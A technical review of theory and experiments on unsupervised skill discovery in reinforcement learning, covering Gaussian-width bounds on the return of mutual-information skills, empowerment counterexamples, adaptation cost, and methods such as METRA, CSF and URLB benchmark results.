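$$w(T) = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\sup_{t\in T}\,\langle g,t\rangle\Big]$$

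The Gaussian width of a set measures how far the set extends in a random direction, on average. According to *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016), in $n$ dimensions it is roughly $\sqrt{n}/2$ times the set's ordinary width averaged over all directions. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012) lists two changes to the set that leave the Gaussian width the same. One is shifting the whole set, so subtracting the average occupancy has no effect. The other is adding all mixtures of the set's points, so an agent gains nothing by mixing its skills.

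With three states and a uniform $b$, the skills lie in a plane, where the average extent of a shape is proportional to its perimeter. If $L$ is the ordinary perimeter of the polygon that the skills form in the triangle of state distributions, then

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\,L \approx 0.345\,L$$

Two skills form a segment, and $L$ includes its length once in each direction. The distance from a1 to a2 is 0.990, so $L$ is 1.980. Returning from a2 to a1 through a3 instead gives 2.094. a3 lies close to the segment, so the detour adds little length and the skills lose little without a3.

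The same formula gives the average loss in environments where MISL misses more of the vertices. With the six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent that has only the three rotations loses 13% of the average return. With twelve actions on a small circle, the three MISL skills lose 16%, although none of them is optimal for 75% of reward directions. Adding more actions to the circle never raises the average loss of three evenly spaced skills above about 17%. For most rewards in that environment, the best of the three skills is therefore close to optimal.

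### When the bound is tight

Ji and colleagues tested the bound in two small families of environments. In the first, an agent starts in the middle of a five-state environment and chooses left, right, up or down. Each action can lead to any of the four outer states, but is more likely to lead to the one in its own direction. Ji and colleagues varied the *commitment*, the extra probability an action gives to that state above an even spread. The bound was loose when commitment was low and became tighter as commitment rose.

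The reason is that information shrinks faster than return as the agent loses control. When the skills are nearly alike, the KL divergences between them are proportional to the squares of their differences, while differences in return are proportional to the differences. Suppose an action moves a share $t$ of the probability from an even spread to its own target, and we count only the time spent in the four targets. At $t = 0.1$, the skills earn 0.206 on average and the bound is 0.007. At $t = 1$, where each action always reaches its target, they earn 2.06 and the bound is 0.69, so the theorem guarantees only about a third of the return even with perfect control.

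In the second family, each of $K$ actions leads reliably to its own target. The bound became looser as $K$ grew:

| Number of targets $K$ | Average return of the best skill | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 2.28 |

These values follow from the definitions, with $b$ uniform over the targets. The information grows only as $\ln K$. The return grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{K}$, because the standard deviation of each reward is $\sqrt{K}$ and the agent also has more rewards to choose from. Ji and colleagues conclude that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinguishable regions.

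### More information with a lower return

A lower bound does not guarantee that the set of skills with more information earns more reward. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, two actions lead with certainty to two different targets. From the second, three actions each reach their own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has more information ($\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, compared with 0.394) because its two actions never lead to the same target. But its Gaussian width is smaller (0.798, compared with 0.953) because the agent has only two targets to choose from when seeking a high reward.

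However, these widths use a different reference distribution for each start, uniform over two targets for the first and over three for the second. The rewards therefore have a variance of 2 for the first start and 3 for the second. If both starts belong to one environment with three targets, the variance is 3 for both. The first start's width then rises to 0.977, above the second's 0.953, so the start with more information also has the higher average return.

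A small change to the numbers makes the counterexample work in a single environment. Suppose each of the three actions reaches its own target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The second start then has 0.460 nats of information and a width of 1.026. The first start still has more information and a lower average return, so an agent that moved to the start with the highest potential empowerment would choose the worse one for these rewards. Ji and colleagues' conclusion is right, but their example needs this correction.

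The rankings can differ because information and return measure distance in different ways. KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it increases sharply when skills avoid each other's states entirely. Return depends on differences in probability, so raising a state's probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 times its reward to the return, whether the probability started at 0 or 0.5.

### Smooth rewards in continuous spaces

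In a continuous environment, the agent can have unlimited information and still gain almost nothing by choosing among its skills. Theorem 4.4 of Ji and colleagues states this informally, and they prove it with a simple construction. From the start, each of $K$ skills moves immediately to its own target and stays there. All the targets lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one point. The agent spends a discounted share $1-\gamma$ of its time at the start and the rest at the target, so observing the target identifies the skill exactly. With equally likely skills,

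$$I(s;z) = \gamma\ln K$$

This number does not depend on how close together the targets are. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the rewards at any two targets differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the returns of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With 1,000 skills, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the information is 6.2 nats, and the best skill earns at most 0.018 more than any other. Adding skills raises the information without limit but does not change the bound on returns.

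This does not contradict Theorem 4.3. For the same 1,000 targets, the theorem guarantees an average return of at least 3.1 because it assumes their rewards are independent. With a uniform $b$, each reward would have a variance of about 1,000. Neighbouring targets could then have completely different rewards, which a smooth reward does not allow.

*Empowerment* (2013) had already explained that information can be infinite in continuous spaces, since an agent with exact control and exact sensors could store unlimited information in a single real number. Noise limits this capacity in real systems, but a deterministic simulation needs an assumed noise level for its empowerment to be meaningful. A fixed noise level also limits the construction above, because the agent could no longer distinguish targets much closer together than the noise. The result then depends on whether the chosen noise level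 matches the scale on which rewards vary.

### Rewards the skills do not control

Theorem 4.3 also assumes that the scaled rewards vary equally in every direction. Ji and colleagues relax this by giving $g$ a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The same proof then gives

$$J \ge \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\;\frac{I(s;z)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the scaled rewards vary least. If the rewards do not vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

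The actual gain can also be zero, however much information the skills carry (the paper's Theorem 4.5, stated informally). The construction again has $K$ skills that each move to their own target, but rewards vary only in a direction perpendicular to every $u_z$. For example, the reward might vary only in the starting state, where all the skills spend the same share of time. Every skill then has the same return, so choosing among them gains nothing, even though the information is still $\gamma\ln K$. But if the $K$ moves are the only actions available at the start, no other policy could gain anything either. In that case, the construction shows that information doesn't guarantee a gain, but not that the learner passed over a more useful skill.

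The three-action example shows that this can also happen. Suppose only the reward in C varies, with a variance of 3. Both MISL skills visit C 10% of the time, so choosing between them does not increase the average return. An agent with all three actions can take a3 when the reward is positive and a1 or a2 when it is negative, for an average return of 0.138, and the whole gain comes from having a3.

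Other distributions give results in between. Ollivier considers a *goal-reaching prior*, which places a single reward of $1/b(s)$ in a state drawn at random from $b$. In the three-action example, this is a reward of 3 in A, B or C with equal probability. Every fixed policy then returns 1 on average, so the fairest comparison is the gain over a fixed policy:

| Rewards | Gain with the MISL skills | Gain with all three actions |
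|---|---|---|
| Independent in A, B and C, variance 3 | 0.684 | 0.724 |
| 3 in one state chosen at random | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Equal and opposite in A and B, variance 3, and 0 in C | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Only in C, variance 3 | 0 | 0.138 |

The loss of about 5% is therefore specific to one reward distribution. It rises to 22% when the agent must reach a random goal, and it disappears when the rewards only distinguish A from B.

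The third row also shows that the guarantee can be too low. Its rewards don't vary in every direction, so the guarantee is zero, but the skills gain more than under independent rewards. Subtracting the average over the three states from every reward is a simpler example. This removes all variation in one direction, so the guarantee falls to zero. But it changes every skill's return by the same amount, which averages zero, so the average return stays at 0.684.

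### A mutual-information method that nearly maximises average return

If average return is the goal, a learner can also maximise it directly. Ollivier studies agents that reduce a reward to a short list of numbers $z$ and then run a policy $\pi_z$ prepared for that list. The numbers come from projecting the reward onto learned features $\varphi(s)$ of the states. Under the white noise prior, the expected reward given $z$ is $\varphi(s)^\top z$, and the best $\pi_z$ is the optimal policy for that reward. Apart from a constant factor, the average return is then

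$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_z}}\big[\varphi(s)^\top z\big]$$

Ollivier found that VISR, an existing mutual-information method, trains on almost exactly this objective, differing only in how it scales $\varphi$ and $z$. The match was unexpected because VISR was not designed to maximise average return. VISR uses only the features of states, and it models the log-probability of a code given a state as $\varphi(s)^\top z$, up to a constant. Its estimate of the information is therefore linear in the state occupancy, as return is. The exact mutual information $I(s;z)$ in Theorem 4.3 is not linear in the occupancy, so the match does not extend to every skill learner that maximises information.

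A drawback of maximising average return is that it can produce very narrow skills. Ollivier analyses an agent that has only one feature, can reach any state and stay there, and has a discount factor close to 1. Its best strategy is to compare the rewards in two particular states and go to the better one, ignoring all other states. The same is true for any normally distributed reward, although smooth rewards favour two states that are far apart.

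Return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest average return over a set of possible rewards is the optimal policy for their average. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't make these policies more cautious. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward distributions, including sparse ones such as the goal-reaching prior, or penalising the variance of the return across rewards. Under the white noise prior, that penalty favours policies that spread their time over more states.

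### Whether empowerment serves many goals

Ji and colleagues relate their results to the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", which they take from *Empowerment*. The hypothesis is that maximising empowerment, without reference to any particular task, produces behaviour that is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". Their theorem, which they call a partial answer, shows that empowerment guarantees a minimum average return in environments with a finite number of states and rewards that favour no direction. They conclude from the counterexamples with smooth and uneven rewards that the hypothesis is not generally true for current ways of maximising empowerment.

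Even in the finite case, the guarantee supports only a weak form of the hypothesis. It gives every starting state a minimum average return, but the state with the higher minimum can have the lower return, as the corrected two-start example shows. An agent that seeks empowerment would need more information about the likely rewards to know which start is better. Ji and colleagues propose developing forms of empowerment that measure differences between skills to match differences in reward.

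## From idealised adaptation to trained agents

In the minimax theorem, the learner knows the reward in every state and moves directly from one occupancy to another. A trained agent has to find the reward by acting, and it changes its behaviour by adjusting the weights of a neural network. The best starting point for the idealised learner can therefore be a poor one for a trained agent.

### One exact step in the space of occupancies

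Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the learner's adaptation as one step of *natural gradient* ascent. The effect of an ordinary gradient step depends on how the parameters happen to be scaled. A natural gradient step avoids this by measuring the size of a move by how much it changes a probability distribution. In the theorem, this distribution is the state occupancy. If we describe the initialization $q$ by the logarithms of its probabilities, a natural gradient step of size one adds the reward to each logarithm and rescales:

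$$\ln\rho_r(s) = \ln q(s) + r(s) - \ln Z$$

This is the reweighted distribution from the theorem's proof. (If no policy can produce it, the learner has to settle for the best achievable occupancy, and the match with a natural gradient step is no longer exact.)

The ordinary *natural policy gradient* updates the policy's parameters and measures the size of each step by the change in action probabilities. If the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state, a step adds a multiple of each action's advantage to its log probability. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this gradient is much easier to estimate and does not depend on the environment's dynamics, although its measure of distance does depend on the environment, but only through the states that the current policy visits, which the agent can sample.

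The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the agent in the two-room example stays in Y once it gets there, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Raising its chance of leaving X from 0.1% to 1% per step changes its action probabilities in X by only 0.014 nats. But its share of time in Y rises from 9% to 50%, a divergence of 0.55 nats between occupancies. The opposite can happen in the three-action example, where the agent's later actions don't affect its state, so it can change them completely without changing its occupancy.

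To take the theorem's step, an agent would have to know how changing its weights alters the states it visits. Learning this would probably require exploring the environment, and the adaptation objective accounts for neither that exploration nor the return lost during it. Eysenbach and colleagues call the procedure "a very strong (hypothetical) reinforcement learning algorithm". They acknowledge that it leaves out how an agent would collect data, estimate occupancies and update its parameters.

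### A good occupancy with unhelpful weights

The three-action example shows how much the update rule matters. The figures here are calculated from the definitions. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action and takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. At the KL centre, it takes a1 and a2 with probability 1/2 each. If the reward is 1 in C, the best policy always takes a3 and is only 0.154 nats away. Ordinary gradient ascent can't reach it from the centre, because the gradient for an action is proportional to the probability of taking that action, and a3 has probability zero.

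Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. With DIAYN's entropy weight of 0.1, the skills would take a3 about 0.2% of the time. From there, gradient ascent needs about 180 times as many small steps to raise a3 to 50% as it needs from uniformly random actions. The natural policy gradient reduces this ratio to about nine. An agent that learns from samples is slowed further because it tries a3 only once in 500 episodes on average. The KL centre is still the better start under the theorem's worst-case objective, where lower is better, with a value of 0.310 compared with 0.328 for uniformly random actions.

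The agent produces the average occupancy by drawing a code at random and running that skill to the end. No single setting of the skill network represents this average, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks would not generally produce it either.

Eysenbach and colleagues compare their result with *meta-learning*, which looks for network weights from which an agent can learn new tasks quickly. Meta-learning methods train on a set of tasks, and researchers usually judge them by their average performance on new ones. The minimax theorem needs no training tasks and concerns the worst case, but the adaptation it describes happens in the space of occupancies rather than network weights. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the mutual-information objective might have to change to produce good starting weights.

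### Policies that a network cannot represent

Practical skill learners use one network for all skills. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a limited network may be unable to produce some occupancies, which could leave "holes" in the polytope or split it into separate regions. They leave open whether such networks learn fewer distinct skills and how the limits affect the average of the skills.

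Part of the theorem still holds: the worst-case cost of a starting point is the divergence of the farthest available occupancy, since neither half of the repaired proof requires the set of occupancies to be convex. But if the set is not convex, the KL centre may not be available. Suppose the network can represent only deterministic policies, as with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous control. Then only the three corners of the triangle in the three-action example are available. If the learner has to start from one of them, its best choice is a3, with a worst-case cost of 0.426. Drawing a code at random to choose between a1 and a2 makes the KL centre available again and lowers the worst-case cost to 0.310.

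A limited network may also be unable to get close to some vertex. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and takes actions a1, a2 and a3 in the proportions $e^{w}$, $e^{-w}$ and 1. It can take a1 or a2 with probability as close to 1 as we like, but it never takes a3 more than a third of the time. For a reward of 1 in C, its return is at most 0.167, although the environment allows 0.3. Regret measured against the best policy the network can represent does not include this shortfall.

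Researchers are still working on how to feed the skill code into the network. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) uses a learned encoder to adjust the skill policy's inputs so that skills are easier to reuse. Earlier work masked parts of the input for a similar purpose.

### Diversity, separability and the nearest skill

Yang and colleagues' worst-case adaptation cost, in which the agent starts from its nearest skill, is closer to practice than the minimax theorem. But it is still a KL divergence between occupancies, so, like the theorem, it doesn't include network weights or exploration.

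They argue that the skills should be *separable*, meaning that the states one skill visits are easy to tell apart from those the others visit. Otherwise, even a large set of skills may cover only a small region. Maximising mutual information does not ensure separability. In one of their examples, the KL centre is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and four vertices lie at the full radius. A learner with four equally likely codes can reach maximum mutual information only by assigning two codes to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and two to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). It then learns two pairs of identical skills and has no skill at the other two vertices.

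Their bound on the adaptation cost applies the algebra behind the capacity identity to the optimal occupancy for the new reward, $\rho_r$. The skills' average divergence from $\rho_r$, which we can call $C$, is their mutual information plus $D(\bar\rho\,\|\,\rho_r)$. So if two skill sets have the same average, the set with more mutual information is farther from any target on average. What helps the agent is that it can choose the nearest skill. Let the farthest skill have weight $p$ and divergence $D_{\text{far}}$. The nearest skill is at least as close as the average of the others, so

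$$\min_z D(\rho_z\,\|\,\rho_r) \le \frac{C - p\,D_{\text{far}}}{1-p}$$

In the three-action example with a3 as the target, both sides equal 0.426. LSEPIN measures how easily an observer can tell the least recognisable skill from the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that a skill that is more recognisable in this sense has a larger weight $p$, which lowers the bound.

A lower bound of this kind need not mean a lower cost. The proof also compares only skill sets that share a skill and have the same average, and unless there are ties, only one set maximises mutual information. When the sets have different averages, LSEPIN can favour the less diverse one. The table compares two ways of assigning three equally likely codes in the three-action example:

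| Assignment of codes | Mutual information | LSEPIN | Sum of KL divergences | Sum of Wasserstein distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to a1, one to a2 | 0.279 | 0.073 | 5.82 | 2.8 |
| One to each action | 0.237 | 0.030 | 4.72 | 3.2 |

Only the last column, WSEP, favours the set with all three vertices. WSEP is the second objective that Yang and colleagues propose, and it sums the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills. The table counts each pair in both directions and takes any two states to be one unit apart. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from a1 to a2 through a3 cannot be shorter than going directly. With three codes, a third vertex therefore scores at least as well as a duplicate. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, and summing KL divergences in both directions favours the duplicate.

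Yang and colleagues show that WSEP can still miss vertices, and that more distance between skills is not always better. On a line of positions, for example, the two most distant skills go to opposite ends, which may both be far from any task the agent receives. The designer also has to choose a distance between states that reflects how hard it is to get from one to another. Yang and colleagues suggest physical distance where it makes sense, and leave learning a suitable distance to future work.

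They also state a bound on the *mean adaptation cost*, the average Wasserstein distance from each missing vertex to the nearest skill. The published bound is too low when there are more than two skills. Suppose four actions lead reliably to four different states, each one unit from the others, and the agent has learned three of them. The missing vertex is one unit from the nearest skill, but the published formula gives a bound of −1. The formula multiplies WSEP by one less than the number of skills before subtracting it, but the proof supports subtracting WSEP only once. Subtracting it once gives a bound of 1, which equals the actual cost in this example.

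### Experiments with the new objectives

Yang and colleagues first trained agents in a maze with continuous positions. The agent trained with ordinary MISL and an exploration bonus had the lowest score on all three measures, with 787.9 for mutual information, 161.5 for LSEPIN and 15.3 for WSEP. The agent trained only to maximise WSEP scored 1090.0, 286.7 and 30.9. The information estimates are sums over samples, so they are not in nats. The WSEP agent was trained on distances, yet its estimated mutual information was higher than that of the agent trained on mutual information. Yang and colleagues explain that their estimator uses distances between sampled states, so it partly measures how far apart the skills are. The maze test had no task reward, so it did not measure average-case or worst-case adaptation.

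They then compared three agents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to given positions:

| Agent | Mutual information | LSEPIN | WSEP | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | −0.95 |
| MISL with LSEPIN | 127.6 | 20.1 | 15.3 | −0.46 |
| DADS | 248.5 | 31.0 | 26.2 | −0.37 |

The correlation with the task score was 0.95 for LSEPIN and 0.93 for WSEP, which Yang and colleagues take as support for their theorems. But three agents are too few to show this. With only three data points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have a correlation of at least 0.95 in absolute value about 20% of the time. Mutual information had almost as high a correlation, at 0.92. The best agent, DADS, is a mutual-information method, which Yang and colleagues ran with its original task-specific tuning. Its score is one overall figure, not a worst case, and Yang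 and colleagues do not specify whether the agents fine-tuned their skills or picked one.

### Fine-tuning on the Unsupervised RL Benchmark

*URLB* (2021), the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, made it possible to compare skill learning with other kinds of reward-free training. An agent trains for up to two million steps without a reward, then fine-tunes on one of twelve tasks for 100,000 steps. The tasks use a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The benchmark mainly compares methods by their average performance after fine-tuning.

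Skill-based methods did worse overall than methods that seek surprising or varied experience, and no skill-based method had the best average on any task. Some agents learned a task faster from random weights than after pretraining, although pretraining was more useful when agents had to learn from images.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) proposes a reason for the weak results from images. A standard agent's policy and its estimate of future reward both depend on the reward it was trained with, so much of what it learned no longer applies when the reward changes. Agents with a *world model*, a learned simulator of the environment, made better use of the same reward-free experience. A world model also brings an agent closer to the minimax theorem's assumptions, because it predicts which states the agent's actions will lead to.

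Yang and colleagues object that the benchmark is unsuitable for basic mutual-information methods. These methods divide the state space into regions and give each a code, whereas walking, running and flipping require a particular sequence of movements. This explains the poor results, but they are still a problem for the theory. If the state includes the robot's speed, a reward for running is a reward on states, so the minimax theorem covers it.

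### METRA and "Can a MISL Fly?"

METRA, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, seemed to show that skill learning should move away from mutual information altogether. Mutual information ignores how far apart outcomes are, which was also the problem with smooth rewards, so maximising it may leave most of the environment unexplored. METRA learns features $\varphi(s)$ that should differ by at most one unit between neighbouring states. Each skill has a direction $z$ as its code and receives the reward

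$$\big(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can still explain most of METRA's success. They begin with its features. METRA's training procedure does not enforce the one-unit limit for every pair of neighbouring states, but only on average. In a trained Ant agent, the average squared change in features was 0.988, with individual changes spread around that value. This makes the training objective similar to a standard lower bound on mutual information. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in features, the bound is

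$$I(s,s';z) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\Delta^{\top}z'}\Big]$$

The first term is large when the change points in the direction of the skill's own code. The second term subtracts a penalty for how well the change matches randomly drawn codes $z'$. For small changes and $d$-dimensional codes, this penalty is about $\|\Delta\|^2/(2d)$, which has the same form as METRA's limit on the average squared change. With two-dimensional codes, the coefficient of $\|\Delta\|^2$ should be 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured about 0.23.

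When training the policy, however, METRA drops the penalty and keeps only the first term. Suppose a change in features points exactly along a two-dimensional code. If the length of the change increases from 1 to 10, METRA's reward does too, but the reward with the penalty increases only from 0.76 to 2.06, because moving farther adds little information once an observer can easily recognise the skill. Zheng and colleagues call the penalty an "anti-exploration" term. They interpret the reward without it as an approximate lower bound on an *information bottleneck*, which is the information between transitions and codes minus the information that the features keep about the transitions.

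They used this analysis to design contrastive successor features (CSF), the method that Reizinger and colleagues later analysed. CSF is simpler than METRA. It trains its features directly on the mutual-information bound and its policy on METRA's reward. When they put the penalty back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills. Mutual information therefore explains how METRA and CSF learn features, but their policies maximise something else. The minimax theorem concerns skills that maximise $I(s;z)$, so it does not apply directly to either method.

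Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA and four older methods on six simulated robots, using ten random seeds. They measured how much of the environment the skills covered and tested two ways of using the skills without fine-tuning them. In the first, the agent computed a code from the difference in features between its current state and a goal, then ran the corresponding skill. The score was the share of time it spent at the goal. In the second, a new policy learned to choose a code every 25 steps. The paper reports average performance for both tests.

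CSF and METRA performed about equally well overall. CSF covered much more of the environment than METRA in a task where a robot arm moves objects, but less with the four-legged robot. In the tests with a new controlling policy, CSF outperformed all the older methods. CSF's success depended heavily on details that the abstract model leaves out. It failed when the inner product $\Delta^{\top}z$ was replaced with other functions, even though those functions also give valid bounds on mutual information. It was also sensitive to the number of dimensions in the code, as was METRA to a lesser extent. Neither method worked reliably in a game with connected rooms, where the layout changed and the agent could see only part of it.

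### Benchmark results from 2025

*AMPED* (2025) combines a reward for exploration with one for distinguishable skills and reports the best results on the twelve URLB tasks. Its overall score after fine-tuning was 18% higher than BeCL's, which focuses on telling skills apart. The closest competitor was APT, which explores without learning skills and scored within 10% of AMPED. CIC was 15% behind by the same measure. Zheng and colleagues describe CIC as training its policy to maximise an estimate of state entropy, so its results are weak evidence for mutual-information skills, even though it is often grouped with skill learners.

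During fine-tuning in this comparison, every method drew a skill at random and switched to another every 50 steps. This is closer to the theorem's average of skills than using a single skill, although switching during an episode can produce a different occupancy. The agents still updated their network weights without a KL penalty, and the scores measured overall performance on a fixed set of tasks.

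*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) used the same amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning, but its agents learned from images. With the four-legged robot, the paper's method scored 77.6%, CIC 75.9%, APT 62.0% and METRA 53.5%. METRA was well behind the top two after fine-tuning, although it was among the best methods when Zheng and colleagues kept the skills fixed. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But good results with fixed skills do not guarantee that a skill network is a good starting point for further learning.

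### Evidence on the worst case

A direct test of the minimax theorem would start the same learner from several points, including the average of the skills, and search for the worst reward for each. Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments show where skills lie in small polytopes but do not compare starting points. Yang and colleagues define a worst-case adaptation cost but do not measure it in their experiments with trained agents. Zheng and colleagues report averages in their tests, and Ji and colleagues present no experiments in continuous or high-dimensional environments.

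Average scores on a fixed set of tasks can't replace such a test. If every task in the three-action example gave a reward of 1 in C, the theorem's adaptation objective would be 0.054 starting from uniformly random actions and 0.141 starting from the KL centre. A benchmark of such tasks would rank the KL centre below random actions, even though its worst-case objective over all rewards is the lowest possible.
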